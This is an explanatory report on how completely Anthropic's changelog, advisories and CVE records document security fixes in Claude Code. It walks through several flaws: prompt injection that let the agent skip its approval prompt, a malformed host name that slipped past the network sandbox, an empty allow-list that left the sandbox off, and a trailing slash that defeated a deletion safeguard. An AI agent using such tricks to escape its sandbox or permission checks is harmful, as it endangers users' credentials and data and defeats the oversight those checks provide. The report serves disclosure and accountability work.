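# How accurate are AI companies' own records of safety fixes?

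## What records does a company leave when it fixes a safety flaw?

A safety fix is a change that a company makes to remove a security flaw or an unsafe behaviour from a product. For example, a coding agent, a program that lets an AI model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, may have a software flaw that lets it run a dangerous command without asking first. A chatbot's model may behave unsafely by giving a user instructions for building a weapon. When the company fixes either problem, it may leave several public records, a single line, or nothing. A silent fix is a safety fix that the company releases without a public notice that it repaired a flaw.

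People outside the company usually see only the records of a repair. Different people write these records for different purposes, so it helps to follow a flaw from discovery to publication.

### From discovery to release

Employees find some flaws, and the company can keep those private unless the law requires disclosure. Outsiders find others, and many companies pay them for reports through a programme called a bug bounty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs its bounty on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. In May 2026 it closed an older reporting channel and sent everyone to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). A file at a standard address on its website points finders to the submission form.

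Whoever finds a flaw has to supply a working demonstration and steps that reproduce the flaw. In its bounty rules of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to credit the finder, with permission, in anything it publishes. It also asks the finder to tell no one else about the flaw until Anthropic gives written confirmation, so the only record before then is private.

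Staff then triage the report by reproducing the flaw, judging how serious it is and checking whether someone has already reported it. They can treat several reports as one. Anthropic warns in the same rules that it is working on a broader repair for flaws that get past the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and that it will probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates. It also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. The number of reports therefore doesn't show how many fixes a company made, and the number of fixes itself depends partly on how the company chooses to count them.

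Engineers then write the repair and the company ships it. Whether to tell anyone, and in what form, is a separate decision.

### The public records

| Record | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code commit | The developer who made the repair | Everyone if the code is open, otherwise only staff | The exact lines that changed, with a date and a short message |
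| Changelog (release notes) | The product team | Everyone | Version, date, a line for each notable change |
| Advisory | The company's security staff | Everyone | The flaw, the affected versions, the remedy; often a severity score and credit |
| CVE record | A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) | Everyone | A unique number, an affected product, the type of flaw, a description, a link to a public source |
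| Database entry | Staff and software at the database | Everyone | The text of the CVE record or advisory, plus scores and standard product names |
| Public statement | Spokespeople, executives or researchers | Everyone | No fixed content |

The commit is the most informative of these because it contains the fix itself, but outsiders can't see Claude Code's commits. In *Claude Code Release Pulse*, AR (2026) graphed the product's changelog, which covered 385 versions in 5,132 lines between April 2025 and September 2026, and called it "our only visibility" into the team's work because the product is closed source. That is about right for everyday changes, though Anthropic also publishes advisories. Safety fixes have become hard to find in the changelog. August 2026 added 735 lines, and since February at least 56% of each month's lines have begun with "fixed". Most of what a product team fixes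 is crashes and display bugs, and a security fix gets one line among them or none.

An advisory has the narrower purpose of telling users that a flaw existed and what they should do about it. A changelog line such as "improved command validation" gives users no reason to act quickly, but an advisory with a severity score and a version number does.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a shared international catalogue in which each publicly known flaw has one number, the CVE ID, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or more broadly as conditions that allow a breach of a security policy. CNAs are the organisations that assign the numbers and write the records. Many are software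 makers that cover their own products, and the CNA closest to a product decides first whether a flaw gets a number (the rule of first refusal). Callahan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, so it can now write the official records of its own flaws.

In a CVE record, the CNA must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public source other than the record itself. It should also name the fixed version, but does not have to. The CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of making the CVE ID public. A CNA that makes software must also keep its advisories or similar notices in a public place that readers can access without a login.

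An advisory does not always come with a CVE ID. On 3 September 2025, Anthropic published one about a warning screen in Claude Code. The screen had not made clear that choosing "Yes, proceed" let the program execute files in a folder without asking again, so Anthropic reworded the warning. The security company Fluid Attacks (2025) has a copy of the advisory, last modified the same day, in which the field for another identifier is empty. Anyone counting Anthropic's fixes by CVE number then would have missed this one.

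Databases then copy the records. The code-hosting company GitHub's Advisory Database links advisories to the names of software packages so that tools can warn developers who use them. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, lists every CVE record. For years NIST also tried to "enrich" every record with a severity score from 0 to 10, a weakness category and a standard product name. Since 15 April 2026 it has enriched only records that meet priority criteria, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to a NIST announcement quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The rest are labelled "Not Scheduled", according to MeriTalk.

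The least formal record is a public statement, such as a blog post, a reply to a journalist, or a paragraph in the document that accompanies a new model. No shared catalogue collects these statements, and nobody prescribes what they must contain.

### Installed software, servers and model behaviour

Which of these records a fix leaves depends a good deal on where the company makes the repair.

When users install software themselves, they also have to replace the flawed version, which gives the company a practical reason to publish an advisory. The fix also leaves evidence, because both versions exist as files that a researcher who has them can compare. Automatic updates weaken the reason to publish. In August 2025 Anthropic published an advisory for a flaw that could have let Claude Code send file contents over the network without the user's confirmation. By then, as the copy of the advisory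 at Fluid Attacks (2025) shows, the company had forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update. Current users had nothing left to do, so the advisory served mainly as a historical record.

A server-side fix is a repair on the company's own computers. Users don't install it or see it, and once the company replaces the flawed version, outsiders can't go back and examine it. CVE records can still cover such flaws, and the CVE Program has a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for products that exist only on a provider's machines. Changelogs can cover them too. By November 2026 Anthropic was marking some lines of the Claude Code changelog "[Cloud sessions]", for the part of the product that it hosts. But a company has much less need to tell users about a repair when they don't have to do anything.

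A behavioural fix changes the model, its instructions or its filters to stop unsafe outputs or actions. Security records are poorly suited to such fixes. Anthropic's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), harmful content and hallucinations, and directs people who find them to a separate email address. A behavioural fix is usually recorded in a public statement or a new model version, and occasionally in a changelog line. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic changed what Claude Code tells the model after a safeguard has stopped a subagent (a helper that the main model assigns part of a task). The model should now retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user instead of doing the work itself. This looks like a behavioural fix, but Anthropic filed it under "Changed" and did not say whether anything had gone wrong.

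A company may fix a flaw that involves a model without changing the model. For example, an attacker may exploit a coding agent by planting text that misleads its model, and the company may respond by repairing only ordinary program code.

### Who uses the records, and what they need from them

Researchers count and compare fixes to learn which flaws recur and how quickly companies respond. Auditors use the records to check whether an organisation runs software with known flaws. The software company Docker notes that scanning tools and compliance programmes have long relied on the scores and product names in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A regulator can use the records to decide which flaws need urgent attention, and to compare what a company told the public with what it told the regulator.

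All of them depend on four qualities of a record:

- Completeness is whether every safety fix appears. Its measure is coverage, the share of all safety fixes that appear in a given public record. If a company made 40 safety fixes and published advisories for 10, its advisories have a coverage of 25%. Outsiders usually know the 10 and not the 40.
- Correctness is whether the details are true, above all the nature of the flaw, the affected versions (the releases that contain it) and the remedy.
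- Timeliness is how soon the record appears after the company learns of the flaw or releases the repair.
- Checkability is whether an outsider can confirm the record without taking the company's word for it, for instance by a retest, which means repeating the original attack after the company has announced a fix.

### A flaw that left a good trail: CVE-2025-58764

Claude Code normally asks its user to confirm before it executes a command that could do harm. In 2025, the AI Red Team at the chipmaker NVIDIA found a way around this confirmation. Claude Code made an error involving rg, a file-searching tool, when it parsed commands to determine what they would do. An attacker who could get text into the model's context window, the material it was reading, could exploit the error to make Claude Code execute an untrusted command without confirmation.

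Anthropic fixed the error in version 1.0.105 and published an advisory. OSV's *Claude Code rg vulnerability does not protect against approval prompt bypass* (2025), a copy of the advisory in an open vulnerability database, gives the details a user would want, including the flaw, the conditions for exploiting it, the affected versions, and a severity of 8.7 out of 10. It also thanks the NVIDIA team. Users with automatic updates already had the fix, and Anthropic advised the others to update.

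The official CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code rg command had Command Injection* (2025), comes from the catalogue that the non-profit MITRE administers. GitHub wrote it as the CNA. The dates in the various records give this sequence:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September | GitHub reserves the CVE ID |
| 5 September | Anthropic's changelog has an entry for version 1.0.106, so 1.0.105 is presumably already out |
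| 10 September | GitHub publishes the CVE record; NIST and the GitHub Advisory Database list the flaw within about two hours |
| 11 September | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds its own assessment: no known exploitation, but an attack could be automated and would give total control |
| 24 October | NIST adds a severity score and a standard product name |

The records agree on what matters most to a user, which is the flaw and the version that fixes it. The advisory credits NVIDIA, but the CVE record has no credit, and GitHub entered "UNKNOWN" in the field for how the flaw was discovered. The CVE Program doesn't allow credits in the description, but it provides a separate optional field for them, which GitHub omitted. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) rates the severity 9.8, "critical", while GitHub rates it 8.7, "high". The two companies used different versions of the scoring system,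 and GitHub's score is based on the victim playing some passive part in the attack, while GitLab's is based on the victim playing none. The OSV entry lists every release before 1.0.105 as affected because the version that introduced the flaw is unknown, so the range doesn't establish that all of those releases have the flaw.

The account of this flaw is harder to check than the number of pages suggests, because all five share one source. NIST's *CVE-2025-58764 Detail* (2025) repeats GitHub's description word for word. OSV and GitLab carry the text of Anthropic's advisory, and the only reference in the CVE record is a link to that advisory. The independent additions are CISA's assessment and NIST's score of 9.8, which was added 44 days after publication, according to the change history at ICS-CSIRT (2025), a mirror of the NVD. The account is credible mainly because an outside team found the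 flaw and Anthropic credited the team, so someone outside the company knows what happened.

These records don't show how long Anthropic took to repair the flaw, because neither the CVE record nor the copies of the advisory give the date of NVIDIA's report. If Anthropic released its versions in order, 1.0.105 was out by 5 September, so the fix was available for at least five days before the public notice. Such a delay can be sensible because it lets automatic updates reach most users before attackers learn where to look, but it leaves people who update by hand exposed without knowing it.

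The changelog would not have helped them, because it has no entry for version 1.0.105. It skips from version 1.0.97, on 29 August, to 1.0.106, on 5 September, and the single line for 1.0.106 is about file paths on Windows. The copy of the changelog that runs to November 2026 still has nothing between those two dates. Anthropic did report other security fixes there. On 19 September 2025 it wrote that version 1.0.120 "fixed security vulnerability where Bash tool permission checks could be bypassed", and six days later it announced another such fix in version 1.0.124.

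## What did the records say about two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox?

The records of CVE-2025-58764 were consistent about the flaw and the version that fixed it. Two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox are much less well documented, and people still disagree about parts of the record.

The network sandbox limits which servers the agent's commands can reach. The user lists the permitted sites, and all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a small local program that blocks connections to any other site. If an attacker uses planted text (a prompt injection) to get the agent to run malicious code, the sandbox should still keep that code from sending passwords or source code to the attacker.

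Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported both flaws to Anthropic and later wrote about them publicly. He had also worked on hijacking AI agents, the other half of such an attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes how he and other researchers used GitHub comments to take over agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

### The two flaws

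The empty-list flaw affected users who left the list of permitted sites empty to block all network access. Claude Code turned on its restrictions only when the list had at least one entry, so an empty list let it connect to anything.

The host-name flaw affected lists of allowed addresses that included a wildcard, an entry that permits every address ending in a given name. The filter checked the end of the requested name, but the operating system stopped reading at a hidden character in the middle, so a malformed name could pass the filter and lead to the attacker's server.

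Both errors were in sandbox-runtime, an open-source library that Anthropic publishes separately and builds into Claude Code. The empty-list flaw left users who permitted no sites without any network restrictions, although Anthropic had documented that an empty list meant no network access. The restrictions worked if a user permitted even one site. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a small code change, replacing a single test that decided both whether to restrict traffic and whether to start the filtering proxy with a separate test for each.

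In the Register article *Even Claude agrees*, Lyons (2026) lists what an attacker could have taken through the host-name flaw, including cloud and GitHub credentials and data from a company's internal systems. Guan advised people who had used wildcards on machines with credentials to treat the whole period as "a potential exfiltration event". Neither Lyons nor SecurityWeek reports an actual theft. The security vendor Penligent says the harm to any one user depends on the configuration, the files and credentials within reach, and whether code under an attacker's influence ever ran.

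### The order of events

The dates in the table come from Guan, Anthropic's statements to the press and the vulnerability databases. The release dates for March and April 2026 come from *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), which recorded them on 5 April from npm, the registry where developers download JavaScript software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Anthropic makes the sandbox generally available, in Claude Code 2.0.24 |
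| 18 November | A GitHub user, bendrucker, raises the empty-list flaw on GitHub |
| 21 November | Guan reports the same flaw through HackerOne |
| 24 November | Anthropic fixes the library, in sandbox-runtime 0.0.16 |
| 26 November | Anthropic releases the fix to users in Claude Code 2.0.55; the changelog has a line about proxy DNS |
| 2 December | GitHub reserves CVE-2025-66479 |
| 4 December | Anthropic's advisory and GitHub's CVE record appear, both for the library only |
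| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic commits a fix for the host-name flaw to the library's public repository |
| 30 March | Claude Code 2.1.88 appears on npm |
| 31 March | Claude Code 2.1.89 appears on npm |
| 1 April | Claude Code 2.1.90 appears on npm |
| 3 April | Guan reports the host-name flaw; Anthropic closes the report as a duplicate |
| 20 May | Guan publishes his findings, and SecurityWeek and The Register cover them |

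Anthropic responded quickly to the empty-list flaw, fixing the library three days after Guan's report and Claude Code two days later. The flaw was in Claude Code for 37 days. The host-name flaw lasted more than five months. Anthropic has not said when its staff found it, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time the repair took.

Some information about both flaws was public before users had the fixes. The GitHub discussion of the empty-list flaw began eight days before the release of Claude Code 2.0.55, and the commit that repaired the host-name flaw came three days before the earliest release that could have contained it. Someone who watched the library's repository could have learned of either flaw while every installed copy of Claude Code still had it, but ordinary users had no reason to look there.

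### What Anthropic published about each flaw

| Record | Empty-list flaw | Host-name flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | Public, in the library's repository | Public, in the library's repository |
| Claude Code changelog | A line about proxy DNS, nothing about the sandbox | Nothing, according to Guan |
| Advisory for the library | 4 December 2025 | None known |
| Advisory for Claude Code | None known | None known |
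| CVE record | CVE-2025-66479, for the library only, severity 1.8 out of 10 | None known |
| Public statement | Refusal of a separate CVE ID, as Guan reported it | Replies to SecurityWeek and The Register in May 2026 |

The library's commits include both fixes, the CVE catalogue includes one, and Claude Code's advisories include neither.

The changelog for version 2.0.55 listed a fix for "proxy DNS resolution being forced on by default". DNS is the system that turns a site's name into a numerical address. Guan took this line to be Anthropic's description of the sandbox fix, with the security problem left out. But it may describe a different change. Salis, who summarised the release for the news site Aigazine, wrote that proxy DNS resolution had become optional, with a setting to turn it on. That has little to do with how the sandbox treats an empty list. If Salis is right, Anthropic left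 the sandbox fix out of the changelog altogether rather than disguising it. Users are no better informed in either case, but a researcher who searches changelogs for vaguely worded security fixes could count this line by mistake.

The advisory for the empty-list flaw is accurate but does not mention Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which says that the library did not properly enforce the network sandbox when the user had configured no permitted domains, and that version 0.0.16 has the patch. The CVE record does not mention Claude Code either. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-66479*, a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that GitHub entered only one affected product, sandbox-runtime before 0.0.16. It lists the vendor as "anthropic-experimental", the GitHub account that holds the library. Someone who searched the catalogue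 for Claude Code would not have found the flaw.

Scanning tools that look for vulnerable packages by name may have missed it too. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* reports that Anthropic packaged almost all of version 2.1.92 as a single JavaScript file of about 13 megabytes, with a few helper programs beside it. If Anthropic packaged the versions of autumn 2025 the same way, the vulnerable library was inside that file, and a scanner looking for a separate package called sandbox-runtime would have found nothing.

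The severity score was not alarming either. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) shows how GitHub arrived at 1.8. GitHub assumed that the attacker was already acting on the victim's machine with high privileges, that the attack required a special condition, and that the worst result was a limited loss of confidential data. The special condition is fair, because the user had to have an empty list. The assumption of high privileges is hard to defend for Claude Code, where an attacker only needs to get the agent to read some text. Guan thought the score understated the danger for people who had relied on the documentation, and he has a good case for users of Claude Code. However, GitHub was scoring the library, which was the only product listed in the record.

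Copies of the record show different values for this number. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 1.8. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-66479*, from the Croatian national team, lists 0.0, with "None" in every field for impact. The Croatian page probably displayed a zero because it had no score in the format it needed, but a reader could easily think the flaw had been found harmless.

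A smaller discrepancy is that Guan says the CVE record was published on 2 December, when GitHub had only reserved the number. The record appeared on 4 December, about four hours after the advisory, whose publication time is given in CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025). Users of the library were therefore notified eight days after Anthropic had fixed Claude Code.

The commit was the only public record of the fix for the host-name flaw. An Anthropic spokesperson told Lyons, correctly, that "anyone can view" it. But to use it as a safety notice, a Claude Code user would have to know that the library exists, follow its repository, recognise the change as a security fix and work out which release of Claude Code included it. Anthropic and Guan, who both know the product well, disagree about which release that was.

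### Who found the empty-list flaw?

Lyons writes that Guan found and reported both flaws, but SecurityWeek attributes the discovery of the empty-list flaw to a different researcher. Anthropic thanks only bendrucker in its advisory.

Guan's dates explain most of the disagreement. Guan says that bendrucker raised the problem on GitHub on 18 November, and that he himself found it independently and reported it through HackerOne on 21 November, with a demonstration that it could be exploited in Claude Code itself. If he is right, SecurityWeek is correct about who was first, and Lyons is correct that Guan found and reported the flaw, though he was not the only one.

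The credit matters mainly because the two reports differed. bendrucker reported a fault in the library, and Guan showed Anthropic what that fault did in Claude Code. Anthropic's advisory covers the library, credits bendrucker, and does not mention Guan's demonstration. Someone who read only the advisory would not learn that Anthropic had received evidence about Claude Code before deciding what to publish.

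### Which version fixed the host-name flaw?

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had shipped the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan lists every version from 2.0.24 through 2.1.89 as vulnerable, which makes 2.1.90 the first safe version. Lyons reports that Guan doesn't dispute Anthropic's timeline and called it "not the core issue". Guan may have meant only that Anthropic found the flaw before he did. His published range still conflicts with Anthropic's account on two versions, 2.1.88 and 2.1.89.

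Nobody can now settle this by downloading 2.1.88 from npm, because Anthropic withdrew it for a reason unrelated to the sandbox. Anthropic had accidentally included a source map, a file that lets people turn the compressed program back into readable code. *Inside Claude Code*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and posted more than 512,000 lines of code. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* confirms that Anthropic then removed the package from npm. On 5 April the registry still listed the version, but its download link returned an error.

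The version that Anthropic names as the fix was therefore available on npm for a few days at most. The next version followed 25 hours later. Neither SecurityWeek nor Lyons mentions the withdrawal, and *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* found nothing about the source map in the changelog entries for the four versions after 2.1.88. A reader of the press coverage who looked for the fixed version would have found it missing, with no explanation in the changelog.

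The spokesperson's date of 31 March for 2.1.88 is also slightly off. npm recorded that version as published at 22:36 UTC on 30 March, and Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means* reports that Anthropic's own changelog gives the same date. It was already 31 March in much of Europe, so time zones could explain the difference. The spokesperson could also have confused 2.1.88 with 2.1.89, which did come out on 31 March. The two accounts would still conflict, though, because Guan considers 2.1.89 vulnerable too.

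There are at least three ways to explain the conflict:

- Anthropic is right, and Guan's range is too long by two versions.
- Guan is right, and the fix reached the library on 27 March but did not get into Claude Code until 2.1.90.
- Each is right about one version. Anthropic included the fix in 2.1.88, withdrew that release, and built 2.1.89 from older code without it.

No public evidence favours the third explanation, but a fix could get lost when a withdrawn release is replaced in a hurry. Testing 2.1.89 would resolve much of the dispute. If the malformed host name fails there, Guan's range is wrong. If it works, Anthropic's answer was at best incomplete, because people who moved from 2.1.88 to 2.1.89 would have lost their protection. The general method for such disputes is to test each release in turn, which here would require an unofficial copy of 2.1.88.

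The two accounts differ by only 49 hours, the time between the releases of 2.1.88 and 2.1.90. This makes no difference to most users, and anyone who installed 2.1.90 or later is safe according to both accounts. It does matter to a company that kept using 2.1.89 or that has to establish exactly when its machines were exposed.

Anthropic and Guan would agree that the host-name flaw affected a larger group, the people who chose the version of Claude Code labelled "stable" on 5 April. npm lets a publisher attach labels to versions, and that day, two days after Guan's report, the "stable" label was still on 2.1.85, which is older than both candidates for the fix. The number of people who chose it that day is unknown, but an advisory with a version number would have given them a reason to choose a newer release.

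Without an official notice, other organisations made their own from the press coverage, and they passed the conflict on:

| Source | Version it treats as fixed | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | 2.1.88 | Install the latest version immediately |
| OffSeq | 2.1.88 | Update "when convenient" |
| ThreatCluster | 2.1.90 | Update immediately, and update the library to 0.0.43 |

ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national response team, gives the safest advice of these, which is to install the latest version, since all the accounts agree that it was fixed. OffSeq's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (2026), an entry in a commercial threat feed that labels its recommendations as AI-suggested, tells users that version 2.1.88 or later is enough. ThreatCluster, another feed, follows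 Guan. A security team running 2.1.89 would have been safe according to OffSeq but in urgent need of an update according to ThreatCluster. If Anthropic had published an advisory, all three could have copied the same version number, even if it later needed correcting.

### Do Anthropic's replies hold up?

When Guan asked for a Claude Code CVE ID for the empty-list flaw, Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". It told reporters that its security team had found and fixed the host-name flaw before his report arrived.

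The CVE rules support the refusal. The CVE Program's current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026, after all of these events, and a change in the rules doesn't apply retroactively to existing IDs and records. The relevant text is version 4.1.0, in force from 14 May 2025. On this question the two versions are the same:

| Subject | Clause in 4.1.0 | Clause in 4.2.0 | What it requires |
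|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a library | 4.1.12 | 4.1.11 | A CNA must not treat the update as a new vulnerability in the product that uses the library; an advisory for the product should cite the library's CVE ID |
| Several products with the same flawed code | 4.2.13 | 4.2.13 | A CNA must not assign more than one CVE ID; the products share it |

Claude Code was vulnerable to the empty-list flaw because it contained the library's code, so a second CVE ID for the flaw would have broken clause 4.2.13. The clause makes sense because thousands of products may include one popular library, and if each got its own CVE ID for the same mistake, nobody could tell how many flaws there were. Guan's counterexample was a severe flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. The makers of React and of Next.js, a product built on it, each announced a CVE ID for that flaw. This shows that other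 companies did what Guan wanted, but not that the rules allow it. If Next.js was vulnerable only because it contained React's code, the rules don't allow a second CVE ID.

Anthropic's reply is much weaker as a reason for not telling Claude Code users. Under clause 4.2.13 the products share the library's ID, so GitHub could have listed Claude Code versions before 2.0.55 as a second affected product in the same CVE record. The clause on updating libraries also allows for a product to have its own advisory, and recommends that it link to the library's CVE ID. The CVE Program did not require Anthropic to write such an advisory, but it did allow it. Anthropic could have published a page for Claude Code users that listed CVE-2025-66479 and version 2.0.55, and still complied with every clause.

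In December, Guan argued that Claude Code deserved its own CVE ID or at least an advisory. In May, he told Lyons that companies can reasonably differ about CVE IDs, "but the advisory is a must". His later position is stronger because the rules don't forbid publishing an advisory.

The shared-library rule doesn't justify the lack of records for the host-name flaw. The rule prevents one flaw from getting a second number, but the host-name flaw has no number for either the library or the product. The host-name flaw also isn't part of the empty-list flaw. Anthropic fixed the two in different code, four months apart, and clause 4.2.11 recommends separate numbers for flaws that a developer can fix independently.

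Anthropic's claim to have found the host-name flaw first is credible, because its public commit of 27 March is a week older than Guan's report and Guan accepts the order of events. That is a good reason to close his report as a duplicate and pay no bounty, but it doesn't affect whether users should be told about the flaw. Clause 4.2.2.2 recommends public disclosure and a CVE ID when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. It makes no exception for flaws that the supplier discovered. Users of the stable version needed to act, and users with wildcards and credentials needed to assess their risk, since installing a fix would not secure a password that an attacker had stolen in January.

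Anthropic can argue that it broke no rule, because clause 4.2.2.2 is a recommendation and the rules bind CNAs, which Anthropic was not in the spring of 2026. GitHub had issued the CVE number for the empty-list flaw, and there is no sign that anyone asked GitHub for another. Anthropic could also point out that most users probably received the fix automatically, but in August 2025 it had still published an advisory after a forced update.

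Guan also told Lyons that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox, because users without one know that they are unprotected. This goes too far as a general claim, because a sandbox with the host-name flaw still blocked ordinary connections to unlisted sites, and an attacker needed a specially built name to get past it. The argument fits the empty-list flaw much better, because that flaw turned the restrictions off entirely for people who had chosen an empty list to block all connections.

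### Has Anthropic published anything since?

By early December 2026, the host-name flaw still appeared to have no advisory or CVE record. The December 2025 advisory appears to be the only one for sandbox-runtime, and Anthropic does not seem to have published one for Claude Code about either flaw.

Anthropic has no general policy of keeping sandbox flaws out of its advisories, since it published advisories for other flaws in Claude Code's sandbox during the same period. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), published on 6 February, describes how malicious code inside the sandbox could create a missing settings file and plant commands in it, which Claude Code would run with the user's full privileges the next time it started. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. GitLab has copies of advisories for two more flaws. CVE-2026-39861 could also lead to code running outside the sandbox. CVE-2026-55607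 is a flaw of the same general kind, and its advisory's references include the much later release 2.1.163.

Those three flaws differ from the host-name flaw in two ways that might explain why they were treated differently. They let an attacker run code outside the sandbox, which is usually worse than letting data out of it. They were also found by outsiders. Anthropic thanks someone on HackerOne in each advisory, but it told Lyons that the host-name flaw was "an internal finding". An outside finder expects credit and can publish if the company doesn't. Three advisories are too few to show that who finds a flaw determines whether it is recorded, but they suggest that flaws found by staff are the most likely to go unrecorded.

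Anthropic could also report security fixes in the changelog. On 17 March 2026, ten days before the commit for the host-name flaw, it listed a sandbox fix in version 2.1.78 under the label "Security:". Claude Code had been running without its sandbox, and without warning, when software that the sandbox needed was missing. It now displays a warning at startup. For a user, this is nearly the same problem as the empty-list flaw, because the sandbox is off when the settings show it as on. Anthropic described the missing-software problem openly in one line.

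Anthropic has been a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) since July 2026 and no longer depends on GitHub for CVE numbers. The CVE Program's assignment rules set no time limit for older flaws, so Anthropic could still create a record for the host-name flaw that includes the version it considers fixed.

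## How many safety fixes never reach a public record?

Nobody has published an industry-wide figure for the share of AI safety fixes that reach a public record, because outsiders don't know how many fixes each company made. Anthropic's repair of the host-name flaw was missing from every notice ordinary users read, but one case doesn't show how common such omissions are.

Researchers have made several partial counts, but they define "fix" and "record" differently, so averaging their percentages would be a mistake.

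### Security fixes in the Claude Code changelog

The most detailed count for an AI product comes from Backslash Security, a company that sells tools for overseeing coding agents. *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* (Pik, 2026) reports that the company's staff read Anthropic's changelog for every Claude Code release from 2.1.89 to 2.1.162 (31 March to 3 June 2026). They found more than thirty security-related fixes and matched each to a version and a date. They also installed some of the old versions in a lab and confirmed that a number of the flaws were real.

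Pik explains eight of the fixes in detail, and some of the flaws were serious. Claude Code treated `find`, a command that searches for files, as harmless, so a user who allowed every `find` command also allowed it to delete files and start other programs. A safeguard against erasing the user's home folder compared the exact text of the command, so a slash at the end of the folder's name bypassed it. Companies could list the outside tools Claude Code was allowed to connect to, but one badly written entry made it ignore the whole list without warning.

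Nobody can repeat Pik's count exactly, because he gives no rule for deciding which fixes are relevant to security and lists only about half of the thirty. Under different rules, a researcher reading Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for 10 to 18 April could count three security fixes or at least eight. Anthropic labelled three lines "Security:", all in version 2.1.113, but at least five other lines plainly concern security too. These include a fix for "a command injection vulnerability" and a change that stopped Claude Code from running commands outside the sandbox without asking.

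Anthropic's later notices are no easier to count. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a weekly digest that part of a command could no longer be hidden from permission checks, alongside the removal of a preview feature. In November, Anthropic listed under "Changed" that a copy command written with its full path now gets the same checks as the short form. The entry doesn't make clear whether this fixed a flaw or added a precaution. The web version of the changelog also now collapses long lists of bug fixes, so readers have to open them to count the fixes.

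### How many of those fixes had an advisory?

Pik doesn't give a number. He writes that the changelog line was "the only notice" and that Anthropic has no security advisory feed. This is wrong in general, because Anthropic publishes advisories in Claude Code's GitHub repository. In July 2026, goard, a site that displays information from GitHub, listed 30 of them, 29 with a CVE ID. But Pik appears to be right about his eight examples, since none matches the title of any listed advisory.

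We can also set an upper limit on coverage. Anthropic published eight advisories between April and the end of June. Its list has no version numbers, but the vulnerability trackers vuln.today and CVELogic give them for three of the flaws.

| Advisory published (2026) | CVE ID | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | CVE-2026-35603 | Unsafe loading of system-wide settings on Windows | Version not listed |
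| 20 April | CVE-2026-39861 | Sandbox escape through a symbolic link (a file that points to another) | 2.1.64, before Pik's range |
| 24 April | CVE-2026-40068 | Bypass of the prompt that asks whether to trust a folder | After 2.1.83, probably 2.1.84, before Pik's range |
| 6 May | CVE-2026-44467 | Missing identity check on remote connections | Version not listed |
| 6 May | CVE-2026-44470 | Local user could gain higher privileges | Version not listed |
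| 13 June | CVE-2026-54316 | Data leak through a pre-approved website | Version not listed |
| 25 June | CVE-2026-46406 | Unsafe temporary file in the copy command | Version not listed |
| 25 June | CVE-2026-55607 | Sandbox escape through a misleading folder name | 2.1.163, one version after Pik's range |

So at most five of these advisories can concern fixes that Pik counted. If all five did, and each covered one fix, they would cover about 16% of his thirty-odd fixes. The real share is probably lower, because none of the five titles resembles any fix he names. But Anthropic may have published more advisories after July, which would raise the share.

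The other 84% of fixes in Pik's count weren't silent, because each had a line in the changelog, and many of those lines described the flaw clearly. But users didn't get the kind of warning that an advisory gives. A count based on the changelog also misses any fix that Anthropic left out of it, such as those for the host-name flaw and CVE-2025-58764. The latter had an advisory but no changelog entry. Some fixes appear in neither the changelog nor the advisories.

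Some of Pik's fixes may not have deserved an advisory. In February 2026 Anthropic published one for a different flaw in Claude Code's handling of `find`. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) rates that flaw 7.7 out of 10 and explains that an error in reading commands let an attacker get past the confirmation prompt. The `find` flaw that Anthropic fixed in April affected only people who had already told Claude Code to allow every `find` command, so Anthropic may have seen the fix as making a risky setting safer. But the users who chose that setting presumably thought they were allowing file searches, and an advisory would have helped them.

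Backslash has a commercial interest in the result. It sells software that shows a company which versions of Claude Code its developers have installed, and Pik recommends it at the end of his article. A high count helps sell that software, as does the idea that no other warning exists. But Pik also praises Anthropic for fixing flaws quickly and documenting "more than anyone", and anyone can look up the changelog lines he cites. The two from version 2.1.113 appear as he describes them. He makes at least one mistake, placing version 2.1.98 two months before 2.1.113 when his own table puts them eight days apart.

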